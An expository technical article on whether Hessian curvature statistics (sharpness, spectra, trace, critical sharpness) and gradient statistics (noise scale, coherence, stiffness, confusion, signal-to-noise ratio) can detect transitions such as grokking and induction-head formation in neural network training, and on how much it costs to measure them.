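# Hessian curvature and gradient statistics as signs of transitions in neural network training

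## Training transitions, curvature and gradient statistics

Hessian curvature and gradient statistics measure how a neural network's error responds to small changes in its parameters. Their main appeal is that researchers can compute them at any point in training, on any network, without knowing what the network is learning. Networks sometimes change quickly during training, such as when they start to generalize after a long period of memorizing, or form a new internal mechanism within a small fraction of the run. The usual methods for detecting these transitions, such as testing for a particular skill, require researchers to know beforehand what to look for. Curvature or gradient statistics would make a general-purpose detector if they reliably changed when transitions happened. But they also change for other reasons, mainly because the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters)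 changes them even without a transition.

A transition is a comparatively fast and lasting change in what a network computes, supported by evidence other than the statistic being tested.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It may have thousands of them or many billions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on the training data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and the total loss is the average over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

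The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a mini-batch, a small random selection of examples, for each step. The mini-batch gradient is the average of the per-example gradients in the batch, so it is a noisy estimate of the full gradient. Gradient statistics describe how long the gradient is, how widely the per-example gradients scatter around their mean, and how much they agree. When two examples have opposed gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

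Most real training runs use some additional methods. Adam and its variant AdamW scale the step separately for each parameter, weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, and warm-up gradually raises the learning rate from a low value at the start of training. Training software also saves copies of the parameters at particular steps, called checkpoints, which researchers can use for later measurements.

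The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space that the matrix scales without rotating. Its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. If the eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss curves sharply upwards. If it is near zero, the loss is flat or has a nearly constant slope, and if it is negative, the loss curves downwards. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Even a small model with three million parameters has a Hessian with nine trillion entries, so nobody writes out the full matrix.

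### A two-parameter example

For example, the two-parameter loss L = 50x² + 0.5y² forms a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at x = y = 0. Its slopes are 100x in the x direction and y in the y direction. Differentiating again gives a Hessian with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 100, with an eigenvector along x, and 1, with an eigenvector along y. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is 100. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and also of the eigenvalues, is 101, and almost all of it comes from the x direction.

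Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, while y shrinks by only 1%. With η = 0.019, the factor for x is −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other, and each jump is slightly shorter than the last. At η = 0.02, the factor is −1, and x alternates between the same two points forever. Above 0.02, the jumps grow. With η = 0.021, x grows from 0.01 to more than 1 in 50 steps, and its contribution to the loss rises from 0.005 to nearly 70. The y direction by itself remains stable up to a learning rate of 2.

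For any quadratic loss with this valley shape, the limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others, and progress is slow along the flat ones, where much of the remaining improvement may lie. The loss can also rise sharply without the network having learned anything new, because the learning rate has become too large for the curvature. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, though, so its curvature drifts during training, and the learning rate affects which values it drifts toward.

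### Transitions with dates of their own

A claim that sharpness drops when a network starts to generalize is useful only if we know when generalization started from something other than sharpness. Such independent timings exist for five kinds of change, but their quality varies widely.

Most image classifiers are unstable early in training, meaning that the random order of the data still affects which low-error region they end up in. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders. They then blended the two sets of parameters in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. If the error rose by no more than 2% between the copies, they considered both to be in the same low-error region and the network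 to have been stable when copied. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 iterations (3% of training) and VGG-16 after 1,000 (1.5%). ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, took 18 epochs (passes through the data), a fifth of the run.

To remove the effect of random data order, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on identical batches and changed as little as one weight in one of them. A change that small made the copies diverge if it came early in training, but not if it came later. With a similar probe, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, placed the shift near iteration 2,500 for VGG-16 and somewhere between 100 and 500 for ResNet-20. These dates differ from the older ones and put the two networks in a different order. The early phase seems real,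 but its end is uncertain by a factor of several, so a curvature statistic that matches one of the dates to within a few hundred steps is only weak evidence that it marks the transition. Calling this a transition also stretches the word a little, because the run becomes more firmly headed for one region without the network necessarily gaining any new ability.

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training set. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect before step 1,000. On the other half, it showed very little generalization until step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Held-out accuracy clearly shows when the jump happens, without any measurement of curvature.

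In grokking, the jump in test accuracy comes at the end of a gradual process. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, and found that it maps numbers to angles at five frequencies and adds them by rotation. They could then remove those frequencies from the outputs of any checkpoint to see whether the training loss rose, or keep only those frequencies to see how well the network did. By these measures, memorization took the first 1,400 epochs, and the circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The test loss collapsed only after that, while weight decay was removing the memorized solution. A statistic that changes at epoch 5,000 therefore gives early warning of the jump in accuracy, but the circuit responsible for the jump is already forming by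 then. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the set-up slightly non-standard; the dramatic cases came from small algorithmic tasks.

Induction heads continue repeated patterns in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They are a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text has mentioned Marta Lindqvist, and "Marta" comes up again. A head in an early layer has already copied onto each token the identity of the one before it, so "Lindqvist" carries the information that "Marta" preceded it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend to "Lindqvist" and raise its probability as the next token. Because this works for any pair of tokens, even nonsense, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson,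 Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for it on repeated random sequences. The paper uses a prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

Across dozens of models, heads with high scores appeared in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the models became much better at using context in the same window. Before it, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th; afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats. One-layer models, which cannot form a circuit of two successive heads, showed neither change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer suffices, one-layer models did acquire the ability and deeper ones acquired it earlier. No scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay fell in the window.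 The timing of this transition is the best established of the five, but most of the models saw the same tokens in the same order, and for large models the evidence linking the heads to the general use of context is mainly correlational.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a language model of about three million parameters through the formation of induction heads and the stages before it. Up to step 900, the model learns which tokens tend to follow others. By step 6,500, it has learned common sequences of three and four tokens. From then on, attention heads that look one token back strengthen, and induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

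Hoogland and colleagues placed the stage boundaries, the steps at which one stage ends and the next begins, using the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss is near the current parameters. They then looked for matching changes in behaviour and attention scores. Validating the coefficient therefore requires the behaviour and attention scores, which are also the safer reference for testing the Hessian. Even these measures can miss early changes, since the future induction heads begin to work together during the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns show it.

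The last case is a slowdown. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of language models during pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) against the step number on logarithmic axes, and found two nearly straight lines with a bend between them. A fitted curve with one break puts the bend at step 5,900 for their 14-million-parameter model and 4,600 for their 472-million-parameter model. For the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it falls at steps 3,700 and 4,600. This dating uses only the loss curve, not curvature or per-example gradients. The timing probably depends on the optimizer, though, since Mircea and colleagues suspect that the larger OLMo model bends later because its warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. This is the weakest of the five transitions, because a bend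 in the average loss is evidence that progress slowed, but not that the network began to compute anything different.

### Why a statistic might move

A statistic that shifts at one of these points in training may have caused the change. Mircea and colleagues argue something like this for the slowdown. They write the change in average loss as the product of two factors, the typical size of the changes on single tokens and the share of them that does not cancel out. Around the bend in the loss curve, the typical size falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, while the uncancelled share falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a factor of ten. They trace the cancelling to per-token gradients that have become almost completely opposed. Another possible cause is steps that overshoot in sharp directions, but curvature along the update direction, their proxy for sharpness, peaks and starts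 to fall before the bend. The decomposition is convincing as accounting, but it is an identity that holds for any run in which the loss falls, so it does not show what would happen if training reduced the opposition and left everything else unchanged.

The shift may also be a by-product of the transition. A network that has reorganized sits at a different point in parameter space, where the loss has a different shape. Hoogland and colleagues describe a possible example in a second transformer, which solves linear regression problems. Late in training, many weights in its final normalization layer go to zero, and the outputs then stop responding to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the increase in degeneracy they measured over the same period. A by-product like this would still work well for detecting the transition, but it would give no advance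 warning, and suppressing it would not prevent the change.

A transition and the change in curvature or gradient statistics that accompanies it may both result from the optimizer's settings. In the grokking runs of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights falls while the circuit forms and drops sharply when the test loss does, and their networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularization. Curvature and gradient length generally depend on the size of the weights, so they could change along with grokking without any direct connection to the circuit. Weight decay is not always necessary, though, since Power and colleagues ran their best-known example without it. In the early phase of training, the learning rate is the obvious candidate. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*,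 found that a large learning rate at the start reduces the variance of the gradient later on, and Kwok and colleagues found that more warm-up makes a run less sensitive to small perturbations. Gradient variance and stability could therefore change together across runs with different learning-rate schedules even if neither affects the other.

The three explanations can hold at once, and separating them takes experiments, not just a single training curve. A good model is the experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which shifts the transition by changing the architecture and keeps the optimizer the same. A statistic connected to the transition should then shift too. The reverse experiment changes the learning rate and checks whether the statistic shifts while the transition does not. Determining whether the statistic is a cause or a by-product of the transition requires intervening on the statistic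 itself.

### The order of work

In a network of realistic size, every curvature figure is an estimate that takes compute and has its own error, so researchers first need a sound way to measure it. They then need a baseline for how the optimizer changes curvature and gradients during ordinary training. Against that baseline, they can compare the statistics with transitions dated by other evidence. If a shift still stands out, the next step is to locate it in particular layers or attention heads, because a number for the whole network can easily hide a change in a small circuit. The last step is to test whether the shift lasts, recurs in other runs and survives a change of optimizer settings, because oscillations and loss spikes (sudden rises in training loss that usually reverse within a limited number of steps) can produce similar shifts for a while.

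## Measuring curvature and what it costs

A network with one billion parameters, which is small for a language model today, has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would fill four billion gigabytes. Researchers can multiply the Hessian by a vector without building the matrix, so they do this with well-chosen vectors and work out the few numbers they want from the results. Each product has only one entry per parameter.

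### Hessian-vector products

To multiply the Hessian H by a vector v, one computes the gradient g, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result while holding v fixed. The inner product is g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, so its derivative with respect to parameter i is Hᵢ₁v₁ + Hᵢ₂v₂ + …, which is entry i of Hv. In the valley L = 50x² + 0.5y², the gradient is (100x, y). With v = (1, 1), the inner product is 100x + y, and differentiating it gives (100, 1), the same result as multiplying v by the full matrix.

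This method differentiates twice, but much training software supports only first derivatives. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly, and similar attention kernels typically have a hand-written routine for first derivatives and none for second derivatives. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) turned FlashAttention off and split a model's layers across the GPUs of one machine. This worked for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the second differentiation doubles the memory needed for intermediate results, and only one GPU runs at a time.

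The alternative is to compute ordinary gradients at two points, one slightly ahead along v and one slightly behind, and divide their difference by the distance between the points. Each product requires two gradient computations. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) do this on models whose parameters are split across many GPUs. On a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters, their method took 22 seconds and HessFormer took 90, even though their method used a larger batch.

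If the two points are too far apart, the curvature changes between them, and if they are too close, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. In Granziol and Juarev's error analysis, the best distance, or step, for 32-bit arithmetic is between 0.001 and 0.01. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the largest eigenvalues stood out clearly for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The two ranges meet only at 0.001, so it is safer to try several steps and check that the result is stable.

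### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by starting with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplying it by the Hessian and rescaling the result to length one. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector gradually turns toward the sharpest direction. In the valley, one multiplication turns (1, 1) into (100, 1), and the curvature along (100, 1) is already 99.99.

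The number of products needed depends on the gap between the top two eigenvalues. If the second is 90% of the first, 50 products shrink the second direction's share of the vector, relative to the first's, to 0.5%. If it is 99% of the first, 50 products only shrink that share to 60%, leaving a mixture of the two directions. The eigenvalue estimate would still be within 1%, because both directions have nearly the same curvature, so sharpness is easier to measure than its direction.

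Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured the preconditioned Hessian (the Hessian after rescaling by Adam's per-parameter step sizes) of a 150-million-parameter language model. With batches of 64 sequences, its negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as its positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were much larger. On such a spectrum, plain power iteration would return the most negative eigenvalue instead of the most positive one, or fail to converge. Adding a fixed multiple of v to every Hessian-vector product avoids this by raising all the eigenvalues by the same amount, which is then subtracted from the result.

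The Lanczos algorithm gets more from the same products by keeping a record of all of them. At each step, it

1. multiplies the current vector by the Hessian,
2. records how much of the result lies along the current vector,
3. subtracts the parts that lie along the current and earlier vectors,
4. records the length of what remains and rescales it to length one to get the next vector.

After m products, the recorded numbers form a small m-by-m matrix that is zero except on the diagonal and right beside it. Its m eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of the Hessian, and those at the two ends of the spectrum become accurate first. One run therefore gives both the highest and the lowest eigenvalue, usually with fewer products than power iteration needs for one of them.

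Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends this to the whole spectrum, producing a coarse histogram of the eigenvalues. A random starting vector overlaps equally, on average, with every eigenvector of the Hessian, so its squared overlap with each Ritz direction estimates the share of eigenvalues near that Ritz value. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) explained the method to machine-learning researchers and recommended averaging over a small number of random vectors. With s vectors and m steps each, the method takes s × m Hessian-vector products.

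Meterez and colleagues found one random vector sufficient for their model and used the rest of their compute for more steps. By their rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to the largest one divided by m². Their runs of 1,200 steps could therefore resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, whereas ten steps resolve them only down to a hundredth of the largest. Granziol used ten steps for most of his runs on the 70-billion-parameter model, and Granziol and Juarev used ten on a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Those runs give some information about the outliers but very little about the structure of the bulk, the mass of eigenvalues near zero.

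Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes vᵀHv. Over many draws, the contributions of the Hessian's off-diagonal entries average to zero, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. For example, turning the example valley by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. The vector (1, 1) gives 200 and (1, −1) gives 2, and their average is 101, the correct trace. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product. If no eigenvalue is negative, 100 draws bring the typical error to 14% of the trace or less, and it is much smaller when many eigenvalues contribute. With large negative eigenvalues, the trace can be a small difference between large numbers, and the relative error has no such limit.

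Treating each layer's curvature as independent of the others would require less computation for all of these measurements, but it discards most of the Hessian. Granziol and Juarev compared this approximation with the full Hessian on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For random vectors, the error in the layer-by-layer Hessian-vector product was 94% of the true product's length. Random vectors are a severe test because each layer's part of the true product includes contributions from the 27 other layers, but the result rules out the approximation as a general substitute for the full Hessian.

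### Rounding errors and memory

In exact arithmetic, Lanczos would need to subtract from each new vector only its components along the previous two, because the others would be zero. Rounding errors make the others nonzero, and if they aren't subtracted too, the same eigenvalue appears several times. Granziol saw several of these "ghosts" after 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and recommends fewer than 20 steps when subtracting only two components. Meterez and colleagues found that this two-component method lost accuracy around step 100 at any numerical precision. They instead subtracted the components along all earlier vectors, which required storing them all. For a model of only 150 million parameters, this took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs.

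The evidence on storing these vectors at lower precision conflicts. Granziol and Juarev found almost no difference on Pythia-160M between 32-bit storage and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with another 16-bit format, fp16, and gained none by going from 32 to 64 bits. The results probably differ because Granziol and Juarev looked at outliers and the overall shape of the spectrum, while Meterez and colleagues looked at its far tail. The choice of format can't explain the difference, since fp16 keeps more significant digits than bfloat16. For tracking sharpness over a run, 16-bit storage is probably good enough if the inner products stay in 32 bits, as they did in Granziol and Juarev's tests.

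### Critical sharpness

A much cheaper method avoids second derivatives altogether. Suppose that the optimizer is about to subtract ηd from the parameters θ, where d is the update direction and η the step size. For a quadratic loss, the loss after the step is

L(θ − ηd) = L(θ) − η(g·d) + ½η² dᵀHd.

If d points downhill and the loss curves upwards along it, the loss first falls and then climbs back. It passes its starting value when the last two terms cancel, at η = 2(g·d)/(dᵀHd). Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, a study from Meta, call this step size the critical learning rate. They define critical sharpness as 2 divided by it, so for a quadratic loss

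critical sharpness = dᵀHd / (g·d).

In plain gradient descent, d is the gradient itself. If cᵢ is the gradient's component along eigenvector i and λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue, the formula becomes Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ². This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. Critical sharpness therefore cannot exceed sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the whole gradient lies along the sharpest direction. For Adam, the same algebra gives an average of the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, though momentum makes this approximate.

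Critical sharpness can change while the Hessian does not. In the valley, the sharpness is 100 everywhere. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (1, 1) and the critical sharpness is 50.5. If x falls to 0.001 and y stays at 1, the gradient is (0.1, 1) and the critical sharpness is about 2. This is the measure's main weakness for detecting transitions, because a sudden jump may mean only that the gradient has turned towards a sharp direction.

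Kalra and colleagues trained small networks to classify images, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness rose gradually from the start, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the stability limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In language models of about 100 million parameters trained with AdamW, critical sharpness rose and fell with preconditioned sharpness throughout the run, at a somewhat lower level. The gap can be much wider. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the sharpness, making the critical sharpness one twentieth of the sharpness.

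For OLMo-2 7B, the largest model in the study, Kalra and colleagues measured only critical sharpness, so its agreement with the Hessian at that size is extrapolated from models 70 times smaller. They also lacked the optimizer's saved state, so they rebuilt Adam's averages at each checkpoint, and they used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training. The shape of the resulting curve is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute values.

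### Comparing the costs

To find the critical learning rate, Kalra and colleagues start with a trial learning rate and double or halve it until they have one value at which the loss falls and another at which it rises. They then repeatedly halve the interval between them. Each trial takes one forward pass, which computes the loss without any derivatives. Once the update direction is known, a measurement takes fewer than 10 forward passes, typically five or six. The first measurement in a run can take longer because it starts from a guess.

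To compare critical sharpness with power iteration, suppose that both use the same batch, that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, that a Hessian-vector product takes as much as two gradients, and that 50 products are enough for power iteration. A gradient then takes as much compute as three forward passes, a product as much as six, and 50 power iterations as much as 300. Critical sharpness takes six forward passes, one-fiftieth as much as power iteration. With measurements every 100 steps on batches of the same size as in training, power iteration doubles the compute for the run, critical sharpness adds 2%, and ten Lanczos steps would add about 20%.

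The advantage shrinks when saved checkpoints don't include the optimizer's state. Kalra and colleagues ran 100 steps per checkpoint to rebuild Adam's averages, which alone takes as many gradient computations as 50 Hessian-vector products. Preconditioned sharpness would also need these averages, unlike plain sharpness.

A few dozen products can take only minutes, even for a large model. Granziol and Juarev report 9.4 seconds per product for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a batch size of 64 on eight GPUs, so 50 products would take just under eight minutes. A detailed spectrum can take far more computation. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 products for one spectrum and computed each over 10 million tokens. At two gradients per product, the spectrum took about eight times as much computation as training the model on its 3 billion tokens.

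### Bias from using one batch

All these compute requirements assume that the researcher measures curvature on a batch, since a pass over the full training set for every Hessian-vector product would take far too much compute. Each entry of a random batch's Hessian is correct on average, but the largest eigenvalue isn't. This eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the highest curvature over all directions, and the direction with the highest curvature depends partly on the quirks of each batch.

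When the Hessian is computed on a single batch, its top eigenvalue is on average too high and its lowest too low. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Suppose a data set has two examples, one with curvature 100 along x and 0 along y, the other with 0 along x and 100 along y. The average loss has curvature 50 in both directions, but a batch of one example has a top eigenvalue of 100 and a lowest eigenvalue of 0. The trace has no such bias because it is a sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

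Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, measured how much a mini-batch overstates curvature in a trained image classifier. They took the 100 sharpest directions of a 512-image batch and compared the curvature along them on that batch and on the full training set. The curvature on the batch was about ten times too high. On other batches, the curvature along the same directions was close to the full-data value, and batches of 2,048 images gave a smaller bias. Sharpness itself may be overstated by less than this, because the full data may have sharper directions that were not among those taken from the batch.

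In language models, the choice of data seems to affect the top of the spectrum much less than the bottom. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, ran Lanczos on ten separate batches at one checkpoint. The top eigenvectors were nearly the same across batches and had similar eigenvalues, while the lowest eigenvectors were almost perpendicular to one another and their eigenvalues varied widely. Results from larger samples are consistent with this. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Granziol saw negative eigenvalues disappear when he used more of the model's training data. Small samples may therefore partly explain the large negative eigenvalues that he found in the 70-billion-parameter model and that Granziol and Juarev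 found in the 120-billion-parameter one.

Cai and colleagues estimate the lowest eigenvalue with a variant of power iteration that draws a new batch for every Hessian-vector product, so that no single batch determines the direction. They add a trial amount to all the eigenvalues and set up the iteration so that the vector grows without bound if any eigenvalue is still negative. The smallest amount that prevents this growth gives the size of the most negative eigenvalue. They test for the edge of stability separately, by simulating training on a local quadratic model.

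Researchers usually compare checkpoints on one fixed batch, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled, because a difference between checkpoints could otherwise come from the data alone. A fixed batch still overestimates the true sharpness on average, and this bias may change during training if the sharp directions come to differ more from example to example. As a check, researchers can find the sharpest direction on the first batch and measure the curvature along it on a second batch, which on average underestimates the true sharpness. If both figures shift at the same checkpoint, the choice of batch is unlikely to be the explanation.

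Critical sharpness measured on a single batch may be too high or too low. It is a ratio of the slope and the curvature along the update direction, and the batch that supplies that direction overestimates both.

### Choosing a tool

PyHessian, released in 2019, implements stochastic Lanczos quadrature for moderately sized networks and suits most experiments on grokking or image classifiers. HessFormer handles larger language models on a single machine, and Granziol and Juarev's method works across several machines. Kalra and colleagues have published code for critical sharpness, and Meterez and colleagues have published code for deep Lanczos runs. Hessian-vector products can also be used to estimate the Hessian's rank. Adam's running averages provide a rough curvature signal without extra computation.

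The table gives each method's compute in forward passes on one batch, under the assumptions above. The model sizes are those at which researchers have used each method, or at which memory limits its use.

| Quantity and method | Cost | Bias on one batch | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, by power iteration | About 300 for 50 products; slow convergence can require hundreds of products | Too high | About a billion parameters on one GPU; tens of billions with split models |
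| Both ends of the spectrum, by 10–20 Lanczos steps | 60–120 | Top too high, lowest too low | Up to 120 billion (Granziol and Juarev) |
| Detailed spectrum, by 1,200 Lanczos steps | About 7,200, plus storage for every vector | Both ends too far out | Around 150 million (Meterez and colleagues) |
| Lowest eigenvalue, by power iteration with fresh batches | Several runs of power iteration | Avoids the single-batch bias | Up to 787 million (Cai and colleagues) |
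| Trace, by Hutchinson's estimator | 6 per random vector, about 600 for 100 vectors | None on average, but noisy | As for power iteration |
| Critical sharpness, by line search | 5–6 once the direction is known | No fixed direction; for a quadratic loss, cannot exceed the batch's own sharpness | 7 billion so far; needs only forward passes |

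## Measuring gradient size, noise and agreement between examples

Training computes a gradient at every step, so gradient statistics usually take far less extra computation than Hessian eigenvalues. They are harder to interpret, though, because a mini-batch gradient mixes what the examples have in common with what is specific to each. Researchers use several statistics to separate the two, and some of these are the same measurement under different names.

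### Size, noise and coherence

Let gᵢ be the gradient on example i, and let G be the average of these gradients over all the training data, the true gradient that a mini-batch estimates. The gradient norm is the length of G, written ‖G‖. The total variance adds up, over all parameters, how far the per-example gradients scatter around their mean:

tr(Σ) = average of ‖gᵢ − G‖² = average of ‖gᵢ‖² − ‖G‖².

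Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, and its trace is the sum of their variances. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define the simple gradient noise scale as

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖².

They derive it by asking how much one step can lower the loss. With batch size B and step size ε, the expected loss after a step of SGD is approximately

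L − ε‖G‖² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Gradient noise acts like extra curvature that shrinks as the batch grows. With the best step size, a batch of size B reduces the loss by 1/(1 + N/B) times as much as a noiseless gradient would, where N = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). A batch of size N therefore achieves half the noiseless reduction, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91%. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the Hessian cancels and N becomes the simple noise scale.

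The loss of a real network curves more in some directions than in others, so the simple noise scale can differ from N, which accounts for curvature. For example, if L = 50x² + 0.5y², the gradient at x = 0 and y = 1 is (0, 1). If the noise has variance 1 and lies entirely along x, the simple noise scale is 1, but N is 100. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two usually differed only by a small constant factor in their experiments, and most later work uses the simple version because it doesn't require the Hessian.

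Gradient coherence is ‖G‖² divided by the average of ‖gᵢ‖². It equals 1 if all the per-example gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel completely. Since the average of ‖gᵢ‖² is ‖G‖² + tr(Σ),

1/coherence − 1 = (‖G‖² + tr(Σ)) / ‖G‖² − 1 = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖² = noise scale.

Coherence and the noise scale are therefore the same measurement, so falling coherence and a rising noise scale in the same run count as one piece of evidence.

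The noise scale and the coherence both depend on what counts as an example, which in a language model may be a token or a whole sequence. If the tokens in a sequence behave like independent examples, a noise scale of 256 sequences of 1,000 tokens each corresponds to about 256,000 tokens. The coherence is then 1/257 between sequences and 1/256,001 between tokens.

### Agreement between pairs of examples

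Stiffness measures whether learning from one example helps with another. A small step of size ε against the gradient of example 1 changes the loss on example 2 by about −ε g₁·g₂, so the second loss falls if the inner product is positive. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, define two versions over pairs of different examples:

- sign stiffness = average of sign(gᵢ·gⱼ)
- cosine stiffness = average of gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖)

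In a large data set, the average inner product of the gradients of two random examples is ‖G‖². So if all per-example gradients have the same length, cosine stiffness equals coherence. When the lengths differ, long gradients dominate coherence, while cosine stiffness weights every pair equally.

To measure stiffness, Fort and colleagues froze the network and compared gradients on a fixed set of about 500 images, or about 3,000 for tasks with 100 classes. They used pairs of training images, pairs of held-out images, and pairs with one of each. Stiffness behaved similarly for all three kinds of pair, and fell towards zero once the networks overfitted.

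An overall average can hide how stiffness varies between pairs of images. In a classifier with 100 classes, stiffness was highest between images of the same class, lower between images of related classes, and lowest between images of unrelated classes. At equal training loss, networks trained with higher learning rates showed agreement only between more similar images.

Gradient confusion describes the worst conflict between any two examples. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, define a confusion bound η ≥ 0 by the condition

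gᵢ·gⱼ ≥ −η for every pair of different examples.

Sankararaman et al. defined gradient confusion by a bound, η, on how negative the inner product of any two examples' gradients can be. They proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, SGD with a small constant learning rate quickly approaches a minimum but may stop improving at a distance that grows with η. The bound is useful for such proofs but hard to measure, because a data set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs and a single unusual pair can determine η. Sampling misses the worst pairs, so estimates of η tend to grow with the sample size. At the usual random initializations, deeper networks also have more confusion and wider ones less, so a difference in η between architectures is weak evidence of what each has learned.

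### Signal-to-noise ratio of single parameters

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, compute the ratio of signal to noise separately for each parameter j:

rⱼ = Gⱼ² / σⱼ²,

where σⱼ² is the variance of that parameter's gradient across examples. They use it to predict R, the expected fall in test loss from one small step divided by the expected fall in training loss. For a training set of n examples,

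R = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n),

where Wⱼ is the share of the training improvement that comes from parameter j. Writing out the weights simplifies this to

R = n / (n + noise scale).

With 1,000 training examples and a noise scale of 256, about 80% of the improvement carries over to new data. Predicting R therefore requires only the noise scale of the whole network, but the separate ratios also show which parameters the examples agree on. The unweighted average of these ratios is harder to interpret, because a parameter with a negligible gradient counts as much as one responsible for much of the learning.

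Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network for handwritten digits, varying its width, the number of training images and the share of wrong labels. The predicted and measured values of R agreed closely early in training and less well later, though they remained highly correlated. The derivation assumes that gradients on training and test data have the same distribution, which stops being true as the network fits its training set. Grokking begins only after that point, so the formula is least reliable during grokking. Researchers have since used the ratio as a heuristic in several areas, such as the automated search for network architectures, but *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) calls research on it relatively underexplored.

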